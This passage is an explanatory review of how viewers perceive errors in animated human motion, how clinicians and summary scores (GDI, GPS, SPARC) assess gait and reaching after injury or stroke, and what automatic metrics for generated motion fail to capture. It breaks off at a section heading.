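Reitsma and Pollard used their results to propose a metric for errors in ballistic human motion (motion through the air under gravity). A program can use such a metric to estimate how visible its errors are and keep them within a limit set by the user. An ordinary measure of physical error, such as the average distance from the correct path, treats equal deviations alike, but a metric that follows these results has to penalise a horizontal error more than a vertical one of the same size, and a gain in speed more than a loss.

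Harrison and colleagues object that a metric of this kind may over- or underestimate viewers' sensitivity if it ignores expectation and attention. Distraction can also change how bad two errors are relative to each other, which a fixed set of weights can't allow for. In their data, when viewers' attention moved from the hand to the distant dot, the threshold for growing arms more than doubled but the threshold for shrinking arms hardly rose. The second threshold went from nearly three times the first to about one and a third times.

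Character type seems to be less of a problem for the metric. In *Effect of Character Animacy and Preparatory Motion on Perceptual Magnitude of Errors*, Reitsma, Andrews and Pollard (2008) applied the same ballistic motions to three types of character. Viewers responded similarly to changes in the type and size of error on all three, although they were more sensitive to some errors on the more human-like characters. Vicovaro and colleagues describe the study as comparing a virtual human with a ball, and report that viewers also tolerated gravity that was too strong better than gravity that was too weak.

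The human-like figure gave viewers extra information because they could watch it prepare for the jump. Reitsma and colleagues found signs that seeing this preparation matters, perhaps because the run-up gives viewers more time to judge the figure's size and speed. They found no evidence that the higher sensitivity came from a mismatch between the flight and the crouch and push-off before it.

More recent work on jumps suggests that viewers do apply something like the law of gravity. Yokosaka, Ujitoko and Kawabe (2024), in *Computational account for the naturalness perception of others' jumping motion*, showed people jumps as moving dots and altered their height and duration. Ratings of naturalness were high even for some jumps that differed from the recorded one in both respects. To explain this, the researchers built models around the formula for a vertical projectile, in which a jump of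 height h lasts T seconds with

h = gT²/8.

A jump that lasts half a second should be 31 cm high. An animator who doubles the height to 61 cm should lengthen the flight to 0.71 seconds, and the result may then look as natural as the original. Doubling the height without changing the duration produces a jump that is only possible in stronger gravity. This is a problem for any score that measures distance from a recording, because such a score penalizes a higher jump even if its height and duration are consistent.

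Errors in rotation seem to be much harder to see. A body in the air cannot change its angular momentum, which is its rate of spin multiplied by a quantity that grows as the limbs spread out, so a diver who tucks spins faster. In 2007 Majkowska and Faloutsos edited acrobatic movements and tested how viewers responded to the errors. According to Vicovaro and colleagues, participants did not notice even considerable changes in angular momentum. To catch such an error, a viewer would have to judge the spin and the spread of the body together, many times a second. Software can do this, so a physics-based score could easily mark down a somersault that audiences accept.

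### Thrown balls and a psychometric curve

For their own experiments, Vicovaro and colleagues recorded a man throwing a tennis ball to someone five metres away, both overarm and underarm. They put his movement on a virtual character and changed only the speed at which the ball left the hand. Fifteen people judged whether the ball's path was right for the throw. The experimenters had told them that some clips were altered and let them feel the weight of a real ball.

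A staircase procedure chose the clips. It increases the error as long as the viewer accepts the throw and reduces it after a rejection, so most trials fall near that viewer's threshold. The researchers then fitted a psychometric curve to each person's answers, which gives the proportion of yes answers at every error size. Their curve is a logistic one, which can take the form

proportion accepting = 1 / (1 + 3^((x − T)/J)).

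Here x is the change in speed and T is the acceptance threshold. J is the just noticeable difference, which in this study means the further change that lowers acceptance from 50% to 25%. For underarm throws with a slowed ball, the averages were 14.0% for T and 8.8% for J, which produce this curve:

| Reduction in ball speed | Throws accepted |
|---|---|
| 0% | 85% |
| 5.2% | 75% |
| 10% | 62% |
| 14.0% | 50% |
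| 22.8% | 25% |
| 30% | 12% |
| 40% | 4% |

The original ball left the hand at about 7.0 m/s, so viewers accepted half the throws at about 6.0 m/s. The error becomes visible gradually as the speed drops. A developer who wants viewers to accept three throws in four can reduce the speed by only 5.2%, little more than a third of the reduction at which they accept half.

The top row implies that viewers would reject 15% of unaltered throws, which looks odd. They may have been suspicious after hearing that some clips were wrong, but the averages for underarm throws with a faster ball produce a curve that accepts almost all of the same unaltered throws. The ends of such curves are not very reliable, since a staircase collects most of its answers near the middle. Viewers also differed a lot. The paper's standard error implies a standard deviation of about ten percentage points between individual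 thresholds, so a 14% reduction would look plainly wrong to some viewers, while others would need a reduction twice as large.

In another experiment, with different participants, the researchers replaced the man with a wooden ramp that released the ball at the same speed and angle. The average acceptance thresholds were as follows:

| Thrower | Ball slower | Ball faster |
|---|---|---|
| Man, overarm | 25.8% | 47.9% |
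| Man, underarm | 14.0% | 48.0% |
| Ramp matched to overarm | 34.7% | 24.8% |
| Ramp matched to underarm | 38.8% | 14.2% |

With a human thrower, viewers were much more tolerant of a faster ball than of a slower one. With the ramp, they were more tolerant of a slower ball, although the ball's flight was identical. So a threshold for the ball's speed can't be set from its flight alone.

Vicovaro and colleagues suspect that people judged the human throws partly by distance, using memories of their own throws. A ball released 48% faster underarm lands more than twice as far away, which is perhaps surprising but possible. A ball released 14% slower lands 24% closer, and few people throw underarm at that angle to reach somewhere so near. In a further experiment that supports this idea, viewers accepted short underarm throws if they were high lobs. With the speed unchanged, the researchers could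 steepen the angle by 23.3 degrees, which shortened the throw by 48.5%, before half the answers were no.

This tolerance probably depends on the ball's light weight. In earlier experiments, people judged throwing distance quite accurately from the thrower's movement alone when the object was a 2.5 kg sandbag or a 600 g ball. A tennis ball weighs about 60 g, and much of its speed can come from the wrist and fingers, which viewers of the virtual character could barely see. If the character threw a shot or a medicine ball, viewers might well reject much smaller changes.

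The researchers also tried to correct the mismatch by speeding up or slowing down the man's throwing motion by the same percentage as the ball. This made no significant difference overall. The thresholds for slower throws rose, from 25.8% to 35.6% overarm and from 14.0% to 21.4% underarm, but those for faster throws fell slightly. With only 15 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a real benefit for slower throws. One likely reason the correction didn't help more is that it made the man's own movement less natural. The paper recommends changing only the ball, which is simpler.

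### Timing

Changes of speed within a movement also affect how it looks, even when the path and total time stay the same. Muchisky and Bingham (2002), in *Trajectory forms as a source of information*, describe a 1974 study by Runeson in which a circle crossed a screen in a straight line. The circle moved at constant speed, sped up, slowed down, or sped up and then held its speed, always with the same average speed. The study gave some evidence that viewers could tell these patterns apart.

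On a curved path, what viewers see as steady motion is not steady at all. When people draw, the hand slows down in tight bends, roughly according to the rule

v = K r^(1/3),

where v is the speed, r is the radius of the bend and K is a constant. In a bend with one eighth of the radius, the hand moves at half the speed. Paolo Viviani and Natale Stucchi reported in 1992 that a dot moving by this rule appears to have a constant speed, while a dot whose speed really is constant appears to vary. Software that evens out the speed of a hand along its path can therefore make the gesture look less even.

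When two things touch, viewers also judge whether one event caused the other. Albert Michotte studied this with simple shapes, in experiments that White (2025) set out to replicate in *Michotte's research on perceptual impressions of causality*. One square moves toward another and touches it, the second moves off, and observers report seeing the first knock the second away. Michotte and later researchers could change or destroy this impression by changing the timing.

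In *Push it real*, Hoyet, McDonnell and O'Sullivan recorded one actor pushing another at five levels of force, then shifted the reaction by up to 450 milliseconds earlier or later. Hoyet (2022) reports in *Towards Perception-based Character Animation* that viewers accepted the timing less than half the time once the error exceeded 150 milliseconds (nine frames in a game running at 60 frames per second). Earlier research had put the same limit at 60 milliseconds for collisions between simple rigid objects.

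Hoyet suggests that people forgive more errors in human motion than in the motion of simple objects because human movement is complex and a person can choose how to act. A person can believably hesitate before stepping back, unlike a billiard ball. If choice explained the tolerance, viewers should forgive late reactions more than early ones, but they noticed both equally. Choice may still play a part, since people sometimes flinch before a push arrives, but complexity seems the safer explanation.

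Viewers tolerated much less mistiming in medium and heavy pushes than in light ones, so a single limit of 150 milliseconds would be too loose for a fight and stricter than necessary for a tap on the shoulder.

The researchers also combined pushes and reactions from different recordings. Viewers accepted a mismatch of at most one step on the five-step scale of force, and they minded a reaction that was too strong less than one that was too weak. They judged force well even when one of the characters was hidden. They also found the scene less acceptable when the researchers turned the reaction away from the direction of the push, in steps of about 22 degrees. A game that picks reactions from a library therefore needs recordings at several strengths and from several directions, since good timing won't make up for a reaction that is too weak.

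### Why the same error has different thresholds

Viewpoint affects how visible an error is, partly because of geometry. Suppose a camera stands 1.5 metres above the floor and five metres from a character whose foot slides by 20 mm. If the foot slides across the line of sight, the slide covers an angle of about 0.22 degrees at the camera. If it slides towards the camera, the angle is only about 0.06 degrees. A limit in millimetres measured from the side could therefore be far too strict for a view from the front. Vicovaro and colleagues chose a side view that showed as much of the throw as possible, and they expect that viewers might tolerate larger errors from other positions. *FauxThrow* (2022) reports that O'Sullivan and colleagues also found that viewpoint affected how plausible an altered collision between objects looked.

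Other experiments on collisions found that viewers tolerate some errors better in realistic scenes than in bare ones. This helps game developers, but because most laboratory scenes are bare, laboratory thresholds are a poor guide to how many errors players will notice.

Large crowds are an extreme case, because nobody can watch every figure. Hoyet describes an experiment with crowds of 250 to 1,000 characters in which all the men shared one recorded walking motion and all the women shared another. Viewers found it very difficult to notice the repetition. It would probably be much more obvious with two characters side by side.

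People who control a virtual body have another source of information, because they can feel their real body move. Willaert studied people whose virtual body walked with a distorted step length and found that they did not detect distortions below 9%. As the distortion grew, they felt less strongly that the virtual body was their own, but noticing the distortion was not enough to end that feeling. Nor did noticing it change the symmetry of their walking. A detection threshold would have been a poor estimate of how much distortion these users could tolerate.

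An error or omission that nobody notices can still affect viewers' judgments. Oesker, Hecht and Jung (2000) animated recorded matches from a league of simulated football robots at four levels of detail and asked people to judge the skill of four teams. The observers didn't notice the differences in detail, but those differences still affected how skilful they thought the teams were. The study varied the detail of the animation, so it doesn't prove that an unnoticed foot slide would have a similar effect. Still, developers can't assume an error is harmless just because viewers don't report it.

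### Several errors at once

Errors in real clips seldom occur alone. A jump in a game might float slightly, start a few frames late and end with a small foot slide, each below its own threshold. Viewers might then notice nothing wrong with the clip as a whole.

Signal detection theory shows why this is doubtful. In a two-choice test, 75% correct corresponds to a d′ of about 0.95. If a clip contains two errors at that level, and the viewer combines the evidence from both perfectly, the joint d′ is

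√(0.95² + 0.95²) ≈ 1.35,

provided that the two pieces of evidence are independent. The viewer would then be right 83% of the time. Adding the two values directly would give a d′ of 1.9 and 91% correct, which is too high. Checking each error separately would predict 75%, which is too low. If d′ also grows in proportion to the size of an error, four errors at half their thresholds would together be as visible as one error at its full threshold.

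Viewers don't always combine evidence so well. Someone watching a character's face may miss both a sliding foot and a stretched arm, in which case the second error doesn't make detection more likely. Errors can also interact, because viewers compare parts of a movement with one another. In an earlier study, Vicovaro and colleagues changed only the horizontal or only the vertical speed of a ball, which also changed its angle of release. Viewers seemed less tolerant of this than of a change in speed alone. But when the researchers altered the thrower's movement along with the ball's speed, viewers were no less tolerant overall, even though there was more that could look wrong.

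A second alteration sometimes hides the first. Crowd simulation software often treats each person as a circle moving over the ground, so the shoulders of the animated bodies can pass through one another. Hoyet and colleagues made characters turn their shoulders as they passed closely, as people do in a busy street. This could keep viewers from noticing slight remaining collisions, and it made the crowd look more natural. A metric that penalised every departure from the original walking motion would have given those crowds a worse score.

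## Clinicians' eyes against instrumented measures of movement

Physiotherapists watch patients walk to decide what to treat and whether a treatment has worked. They have more training than the viewers in the threshold experiments, and the faults they look for come from injury or illness rather than from an experimenter's software. Gait laboratories can record the same walk with cameras and body markers, so researchers can compare clinicians' judgments with one another and with the measurements.

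### How well clinicians agree

Studies of this kind usually report an intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between patients:

ICC = patient variance / (patient variance + rater variance + residual variance).

Rater variance arises when some raters give everyone higher scores than others do, and residual variance covers all remaining inconsistency. If patient variance is 40, rater variance is 10 and residual variance is 50, the ICC is 40/100, or 0.40. The ICC is lower when the patients are very alike, even if the raters make no more mistakes.

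In *Reliability of videotaped observational gait analysis in patients with orthopedic impairments* (Brunnekreef, van Uden and colleagues, 2005), ten people rated videos of 30 patients with hip, knee or ankle problems. The rating form had 12 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the arm swing was reduced, and raters could replay the videos in slow motion as often as they liked. They rated every patient again at least three weeks later.

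| Raters | ICC between raters | ICC for the same rater, twice |
|---|---|---|
| Four students without clinical experience | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Four experienced physiotherapists | 0.42 | 0.63 |
| Two experts who designed the form | 0.54 | 0.70 and 0.74 |

More than ten years of practice made the physiotherapists slightly more consistent with themselves but hardly more consistent with each other. They also came no closer than the students to the experts' joint verdict on each patient (0.48 against 0.49). The experts may have done better partly because they had written the questions together and had already settled what each one meant.

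Clinicians who see the same problem can also disagree about how important it is to treat. When the experts noted that a patient spent too little time standing on one leg, they gave it high priority for treatment 72% of the time. The experienced physiotherapists did so 21% of the time, although all four had taken the experts' course.

*Reliability and Validity of Observational Gait Analysis by Physical Therapists* (Matsuzaka, Wagatsuma and colleagues, 2025) compared therapists' estimates of joint angles with angles measured from markers in the video. Twenty physiotherapists watched videos of ten patients at normal speed and estimated nine joint angles to the nearest five degrees. Their estimates had correlations of 0.06 to 0.62 with the measured angles, and agreement between therapists (ICC) ranged from 0.04 to 0.59. The bend of the knee as the leg swings forward averaged 47 degrees, and their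 estimates of it were off by about 20 degrees. The error fell to 12 or 13 degrees with still images, so part of the difficulty is that the leg moves too fast.

The therapists did worst at estimating the angle of the hip as the foot lands. The ICC between them was close to zero, but each therapist's two sets of estimates agreed moderately well, so they were probably applying different standards. The small variation in the patients' hip angles (a standard deviation of 5.6 degrees) also hurt the results. But knee angles at the same moment varied about as little, and the more experienced therapists still reached a correlation of 0.62 on those.

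But a therapist can see that a knee is stiff without knowing by how many degrees, so estimating an angle is not quite what clinicians do at work.

The ICC also gives an estimate of how closely an automatic score can match a clinician. A score that perfectly measured what the raters have in common would still be expected to correlate with a single rater at only about the square root of the ICC. For Brunnekreef and colleagues' experienced physiotherapists, that is √0.42, or 0.65. Averaging the ratings of four such physiotherapists raises the ICC to 0.74 and the limit to 0.86 if their errors are independent. A metric that correlates at 0.6 with one clinician may therefore be close to the highest correlation it could achieve.

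### What a structured scale adds

The Edinburgh Visual Gait Score is a more detailed form that clinicians use with children who have cerebral palsy, a movement disorder caused by damage to the developing brain. *Mixed-methods study exploring medium to longer-term outcomes following selective dorsal rhizotomy* describes it as 17 items at six levels of the body. According to *Ambulatory children with spastic cerebral palsy have smaller bone area*, the rater scores each item 0, 1 or 2 by how far it departs from normal. The total for one leg can therefore reach 34. With this form, all raters look at the same joint at the same moment of the stride and grade the fault instead of only noting it.

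Such scales probably do improve agreement, though it is hard to say by how much. *The paediatric version of Wisconsin gait scale, adaptation for children* describes how Araújo and colleagues tested a similar form, the Observational Gait Scale. Four trained physiotherapists rated 23 videos of children with cerebral palsy, and their agreement was 0.48 for the hip, 0.65 for the knee and 0.68 for the ankle and foot. The last two figures are well above those of Brunnekreef and colleagues' physiotherapists. But cerebral palsy often changes a walk more visibly than a knee operation does, and greater variation among patients raises agreement by itself. A systematic review, *Observational Gait Assessment Scales in Patients with Walking Disorders*, covered two reliability studies of the Edinburgh score and gave both the lowest of four grades for their methods.

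Clinicians need only a video camera to use the Edinburgh score, which makes it attractive in clinics without a gait laboratory. *Prediction of gait subtypes in children with bilateral spastic cerebral palsy* (2026) uses the score to predict which of four walking patterns a child has, a classification that helps surgeons plan operations.

The score is only loosely related to how well patients move around. Folle, Tedesco and Nicolini-Panisson (2016), in *Correlation Between Visual Gait Analysis and Functional Aspects in Cerebral Palsy*, compared it with the Timed Up and Go test, in which a patient stands up, walks three metres, returns and sits down. The rank correlation among 35 patients was 0.46.

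### From joint-angle curves to one number

A laboratory recording of a single stride produces a curve for every joint angle, and clinicians have trouble comparing dozens of curves. The Gait Deviation Index (GDI) summarizes the stride in one number. It uses nine curves: three for the pelvis, three for the hip, one each for the knee and ankle, and one for the direction the foot points. Each curve has 51 points, so the index is calculated from 459 numbers per stride.

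In *The gait deviation index*, Schwartz and Rozumalski (2008) collected such lists from a large number of strides. They extracted patterns of joint rotation, which they called gait features, using a method closely related to the principal component analysis that Troje applied to his walkers. Combinations of the first 15 features reproduced the recorded strides with 98% fidelity, and did equally well on 1,000 strides not used to find them.

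To score a patient, the software works out how much of each feature the patient's stride contains, which gives 15 numbers. It does the same for the average stride of a healthy reference group and takes the straight-line distance d between the two sets:

d = √[(c₁ − h₁)² + (c₂ − h₂)² + … + (c₁₅ − h₁₅)²],

where c stands for the patient's numbers and h for the healthy average. The last step puts this distance on a convenient scale:

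GDI = 100 − 10 × (ln d − m)/s.

Here m and s are the mean and standard deviation of ln d among the healthy people. *Summary measures for clinical gait analysis* (Cimolin and Galli, 2014) explains that healthy people therefore average 100, and a patient with a GDI of 75 is two and a half standard deviations from their mean. Because of the logarithm, ten points always correspond to the same ratio of distances. If s were 0.25 (an invented value), each ten points lost would mean a distance 28% larger, and a GDI of 75 would mean a distance 1.9 times that of a typical healthy person.

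Healthy people also differ from the healthy average, which is why many of them score below 100 on the Gait Deviation Index (GDI). A walk that matched the average exactly would have a distance of zero and an infinite GDI, so the index is not a percentage of normality.

The GDI is still used as a trial outcome. *Exploring the Acute Effects of Stimulating Different Muscle Combinations* (2026), which tests electrical muscle stimulation during treadmill walking, counts a five-point gain as clinically meaningful.

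Baker, McGinley and colleagues (2009), in *The Gait Profile Score and Movement Analysis Profile*, proposed a simpler relative that needs neither the features nor the logarithm. Their Gait Profile Score (GPS) is in degrees, and a higher value means a larger deviation. The calculation has two steps, which HAS-Motion's *Gait Profile Score* sets out. The first gives each curve its own Gait Variable Score (GVS), the root mean square of the patient's differences from the healthy average over the stride:

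GVS = √[(1/T) Σ (patient's angle − average angle)²],

where the sum runs over the T points of the curve. The second combines the scores of the N curves in the same way:

GPS = √[(1/N) Σ GVS²].

Here is a made-up patient with only three curves and four points on each. The entries are differences from the healthy average in degrees.

| Joint | Foot lands | Mid-stance | Foot leaves floor | Mid-swing | GVS |
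|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hip | +5 | +5 | +5 | +5 | 5.0 |
| Knee | +8 | +4 | −8 | −16 | 10.0 |
| Ankle | −5 | −3 | −1 | +1 | 3.0 |

For the knee, the squares are 64, 16, 64 and 256. Their mean is 100, so the GVS is 10.0 degrees. The GPS is √[(25 + 100 + 9)/3], or 6.7 degrees. This is more than the plain average of the three scores, 6.0, because squaring gives the largest deviation extra weight. Squaring also removes the signs, so a clinician can't tell from the GPS alone whether a joint bends too much or too little. The constant five-degree deviation at the hip could come from a misplaced marker.

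Baker and colleagues tested the score on 407 children, every child who had attended a gait clinic over three years, and compared it with their levels of walking ability. According to Cimolin and Galli, the developers proposed 1.6 degrees as the smallest clinically important change, based on the differences between neighbouring levels. Successful treatment of one joint can easily change the score by less than that. If a patient's knee has a GVS of 10 degrees and the other eight curves have 5 degrees each, the GPS is 5.8 degrees, and halving the knee's deviation lowers it by only 0.8, to 5.0. For this reason Baker and colleagues recommend showing the nine separate scores in a bar chart, the Movement Analysis Profile, next to the total.

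The GPS seems to match clinicians' ratings. Cimolin and Galli report that Beynon and colleagues (2010) found strong positive correlations between those ratings and both the GPS and the separate joint scores. But the clinicians rated how far the joint movements deviated from normal, which is also what the GPS calculates. Agreement would be more impressive if they had rated how well the patients walked or who needed surgery. Beynon and colleagues note that judging joint movement is only one part of a clinical decision.

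Newer systems calculate gait scores without a full laboratory. *Gait analysis system for assessing abnormal patterns in individuals with hemiparetic stroke* (2025) tests one that is part of the Welwalk WW-2000, a robotic leg brace for retraining people to walk after a stroke. Sensors track the body during training, and software calculates one number for each of four gait faults. For excessive bending of the knee, for example, it takes the largest knee angle while the weak leg is on the floor. Nobody had proposed objective measures of these faults before, so the researchers compared the system's numbers with assessors' scores from video. Disagreement between raters limits this comparison too. The participants were healthy adults, so the system still needs a similar test with patients.

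### Smoothness and the minimum-jerk model

The GDI and GPS compare a movement with a healthy average. Measures of smoothness don't need one, because they detect unwanted stops and starts within the movement itself. *On the analysis of movement smoothness* (Balasubramanian, Melendez-Calderon and colleagues, 2015) defines smoothness as the absence of such interruptions, regardless of the movement's distance or duration. A healthy adult's hand speeds up and slows down once on its way to a cup, but after a stroke it may do so several times.

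In 1985 Tamar Flash and Neville Hogan proposed that the hand moves between two points in the way that keeps the total squared jerk as small as possible. For a straight reach of distance D that takes T seconds, starting and ending at rest, this gives the position

x(t) = D(10τ³ − 15τ⁴ + 6τ⁵), with τ = t/T.

The speed follows a single symmetrical bell that peaks halfway at 1.875D/T, and healthy reaches look much like this.

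A movement can have less jerk without being smoother. The total squared jerk of this ideal reach is 720D²/T⁵, so taking twice as long divides it by 32 and going twice as far in the same time multiplies it by four, though all of these reaches are equally smooth. Hogan and Sternad (2009), in *Sensitivity of Smoothness Measures to Movement Duration, Amplitude, and Arrests*, showed that jerk measures with physical units can change in the wrong direction as a movement becomes smoother. They see this as one reason why some studies detect subtle differences between groups and others miss obvious ones. The same problem affects mean jerk as a score for generated motion.

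The remedy is to cancel the units. With the total squared jerk written as J and the peak speed as v, dimensionless jerk is

DLJ = −(T³/v²) × J,

and log dimensionless jerk is −ln|DLJ|. Higher values, meaning those closer to zero, are smoother. (Balasubramanian and colleagues print T⁵ in this formula, but the units cancel only with T³.) The following values are for three idealised ways of moving the hand 30 cm:

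| Movement | Time | Root mean square jerk | DLJ | Log DLJ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One smooth reach | 1 s | 8.0 m/s³ | −205 | −5.3 |
| The same reach, slower | 3 s | 0.3 m/s³ | −205 | −5.3 |
| Two 15 cm reaches with a full stop between them | 3 s | 1.2 m/s³ | −3,277 | −8.1 |

The interrupted movement rates as nearly seven times as smooth as the quick direct reach when smoothness is measured by root mean square jerk. Dimensionless jerk correctly ranks the quick direct reach as smoother and gives both direct reaches the same value.

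Dimensionless jerk is sensitive to noise, for the same reason that jerk was so unstable in the example of the stationary foot. Balasubramanian and colleagues found that even noise 100 times weaker than the signal can badly distort the log version. Patients often move slowly, and slow movements give a weaker signal, so the same noise distorts the smoothness measurement more.

They recommend spectral arc length (SPARC) instead, which uses only the speed. The software breaks the speed profile down into frequencies and plots how strong each one is, scaled so that the curve starts at 1. It cuts the curve off at the frequency beyond which the strength stays below a small threshold, stretches or squeezes the remaining range to a width of 1, and measures the length of the line:

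SPARC = −∫ √[(1/ω_c)² + (dV/dω)²] dω, from 0 to ω_c.

V is the scaled strength at frequency ω, and ω_c is the cutoff. A straight fall from 1 to 0 would have a length of √2, or about 1.4, and healthy reaches score around −1.6. A stop adds ripples to the curve, which make it longer and lower the score. If the hand makes two equal movements and the second begins Δ seconds after the first, the curve for one movement is multiplied by |cos(ωΔ/2)|, which drops to zero and rises again. SPARC tolerates noise at about a tenth of the signal's strength.

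Neither measure can compare different tasks. A hand that has to pass through a particular point on the way to its target must slow down there, however skilled the person is. Repetition also worsens the score if the software treats the whole recording as one movement, so 20 strokes back and forth score worse than 10 equally smooth ones. Balasubramanian and colleagues advise cutting the recording into single movements and averaging their scores.

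### Smoothness and recovery after stroke

Therapists commonly grade arm movement after a stroke with the Fugl-Meyer assessment, which scores the arm out of 66 points. *Smoothness metric during reach-to-grasp after stroke* followed 40 patients for 26 weeks and measured this score and SPARC up to eight times. A SPARC value 0.1 higher went with a Fugl-Meyer score about 3.2 points higher.

Most patients improve in the first months, which could make two largely unrelated measures rise together, but this is unlikely to fully explain SPARC's result. Patients also get faster over the same period, yet the systematic review *Quantifying Quality of Reaching Movements Longitudinally Post-Stroke* found no significant association over time between movement time and the Fugl-Meyer score.

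Other smoothness measures have done less well. *Literature review of stroke assessment for upper-extremity physical function* describes a study by Rohrer and colleagues in which recovering patients became smoother by most measures but less smooth by mean rectified jerk, which is the average size of the jerk divided by the peak speed. Dividing by speed cancels the distance but leaves units of 1/s², so a patient who speeds up while recovering can get a worse value. This may explain the result.

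Mohamed Refai, Saes and colleagues (2021), in *Smoothness metrics for reaching performance after stroke*, simulated reaching movements and found that only SPARC was valid among the measures they compared. *Measurement properties of movement smoothness metrics for upper limb reaching movements*, which tested 31 patients, also supports using SPARC over log dimensionless jerk when patients choose their own speed. Dimensionless jerk still has some value. In *Touchscreen-based assessment of upper limb kinematics after stroke* (2025), its significant correlations with clinical tests ranged from 0.24 to 0.48 in size, always in the expected direction.

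Even a good measure of smoothness can mislead a therapist in the wrong task, because the smoother group isn't always the healthier one. *Enhancing safety monitoring in post-stroke rehabilitation through wearable technologies* (2025) applied spectral arc length to the body's rotation during the Timed Up and Go test. Stroke patients scored as smoother than healthy controls when tipping forwards and backwards, and patients with severe strokes also scored as smoother when tilting from side to side. The paper attributes this to caution, since people who fear a fall stand up and sit down carefully. Part of the effect may also come from treating several actions as one movement, which Balasubramanian and colleagues advise against.

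### When a deviation is not a fault

Some departures from the healthy average help the patient. A person who can't lift the front of one foot may hitch up the pelvis on that side so that the toes clear the floor. The hitch raises the GPS but may keep the patient from tripping.

The GPS and GDI also leave out much of what makes someone a capable walker, including speed, strength and endurance. Theis, Ryan and colleagues (2022), in *Associations between gait kinematics gross motor function and physical activity*, cite two studies of young people with cerebral palsy in which the GDI had correlations of 0.41 and 0.58 with step count. Neither study found an association between the GDI and time spent in moderate or vigorous activity. Cimolin and Galli report that the GDI poorly reflected the severity of Parkinson's disease in patients who had not taken their medication, partly because the clinical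 scale took walking aids into account and the GDI did not.

Summary scores also do not always reflect an improvement in walking. *The Utility of Gait Deviation Index (GDI) and Gait Variability Index (GVI)* cites a study by Domino and colleagues of children with cerebral palsy, in which measures of stride and joint movement improved without a corresponding change in either index.

The average depends on whom the laboratory has measured. An older index, the Gillette Gait Index, compares 16 features of a walk with those of a healthy group. Cimolin and Galli warn that one child's score can differ by as much as 150 points between control groups, even when each has more than 40 people. The GDI is much less sensitive to the choice of control group. Still, healthy men and women move differently enough that viewers can tell Troje's male and female walkers apart, so an average over both sexes doesn't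 exactly fit either.

The Gait Profile Score (GPS) does not measure how natural a walk looks. Someone creeping on tiptoe looks natural but is far from the average, while an animated walk can look wrong and still have an excellent GPS. The calculation puts every stride on a scale from 0 to 100% of its duration, so a healthy walk played at half speed keeps the same score, although viewers would see slow motion. Gliding across the floor also doesn't worsen a character's score if its joint angles are correct.

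Jitter has very little effect on the Gait Profile Score (GPS). Adding a random tremor of one degree to every curve would raise a GPS of 6.0 degrees to about 6.1, an increase far smaller than the 1.6 degrees that counts as clinically important. But a one-degree tremor at the hip can move the foot far enough for viewers to notice.

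## What the automatic scores compute, and what they cannot see

Jitter barely changes the Gait Profile Score because of how it is calculated. The scores developers use for generated motion have similar gaps. Each formula uses only part of the information in a clip, so one can often predict which faults will not change the score.

### Distance from a recording

The simplest scores compare a generated clip with a recording of a person doing the same thing. Mean per-joint position error is

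error = (1/NJ) Σ ‖p − p*‖,

where p is a joint's position in the generated clip, p* is its position in the recording, and the sum runs over N frames and J joints. *CleanMDM* (2026), which presents a program for repairing faulty motion, reports this error both in full and after removing the character's travel through the room. Without that step, a good walk along a slightly different path would get a large error.

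Zhao and colleagues also report average variance error, which compares how much each joint's position varies over time in the generated clip and in the recording. Suppose the recording shows a hand waving 200 mm to either side of a middle position. One generated hand makes the same wave half a cycle late, and another doesn't move at all.

| Generated hand | Mean position error | Variance error |
|---|---|---|
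| Same wave, half a cycle late | 255 mm | 0 |
| Motionless in the middle | 127 mm | 20,000 mm² |

The motionless hand has half the position error of the waving one. Variance error correctly ranks the waving hand as better, but it doesn't depend on the order of the frames. Shuffling the frames of a perfect wave would leave its variance error at zero.

Zhu and colleagues' more basic objection is that a recording is only one of many good responses to a prompt. Position error is therefore better suited to repair and reconstruction, which have a right answer, than to generation.

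### Acceleration and jerk

Mean jerk needs no matching recording. Cohan and van de Panne (2026), in *Less Noise, More Motion*, calculate it from four neighbouring frames as the average of

f³ ‖pₙ₊₂ − 3pₙ₊₁ + 3pₙ − pₙ₋₁‖

over all joints and frames, where f is the frame rate. Mean acceleration is the average of f² ‖pₙ₊₁ − 2pₙ + pₙ₋₁‖. They tested generators on HumanML3D, a collection of 14,616 motions with text descriptions, at 20 frames per second. Its real test motions have a mean jerk of 48.9 m/s³.

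Researchers disagree about what a good jerk value is. *From Digital Human Interactions to Physics-Based Humanoid Skills* (2026) describes motion with lower jerk as smoother and more physically plausible. Cohan and van de Panne instead aim to match the jerk of real motion and count anything below it as over-smoothed, including the output of two well-known generators in their comparison, MDM (39.2) and MotionDiffuse (40.1).

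Their reading is better, since a figure that never moves has no jerk. But an average that matches real motion can still mislead. If half of a generator's clips have a jerk of 20 and the other half 78, the mean is 49, even though every clip is either too smooth or too rough.

### Feet, floor and bones

To score foot sliding, software counts the frames in which a foot is near the floor, then reports the share of them in which it moves too fast. The limits vary. *RoHM* (2024), which reconstructs motion from video, uses different heights for the toes and the ankle:

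| Source | Foot is near the floor | Foot is sliding |
|---|---|---|
| *CleanMDM* | below 80 mm | above 100 mm/s |
| *RoHM* | toes below 100 mm, ankle below 150 mm | above 100 mm/s |
| *AnimateCanvas* | below 50 mm | above 300 mm/s |

A foot that skims the floor at 200 mm/s counts as sliding in every frame under the first two rules and in none under the third. Such scores are comparable only if they use the same limits, and Zhu and colleagues note that the field has no standard measure of physical plausibility. The share of sliding frames also doesn't measure how severe the sliding is, because feet moving at 110 mm/s and 1,000 mm/s count equally. *PhysDiff* (2022), which corrects motion in a physics simulator, accounts for severity by averaging the horizontal distance a foot moves while it touches the ground.

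*CleanMDM*'s rule would count few or no frames if the whole character were raised by 100 mm, so many papers also report floating and floor penetration. *PhysDiff* measures penetration at the lowest point of the body's surface and ignores anything under 5 mm. Cohan and van de Panne average max(0, −y) over all joints and frames, where y is each joint's height above the floor. This average can be tiny even when the fault is obvious. If one of 22 joints is 20 mm below the floor in a tenth of the frames, the score is only 0.09 mm.

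Floating and sliding aren't always faults. *Biomechanics-Guided Residual Approach to Generalizable Human Motion Generation and Estimation* (2025) points out that real motion datasets include crawling, climbing stairs and swimming, so a generator's floating and sliding scores should be close to those of the real data, not to zero.

Any change in bone length is a fault in human motion. Generators that output joint positions can stretch the limbs by accident. Cohan and van de Panne measure the average change in bone length from frame to frame. *EDGE* (2022), which presents a dance generator of the same name, reports that bone lengths in dances by an earlier generator, Bailando, varied by up to 20% in either direction. Harrison and colleagues suggested 20% as the upper limit for length changes that viewers might miss while looking elsewhere.

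### Physical foot contact

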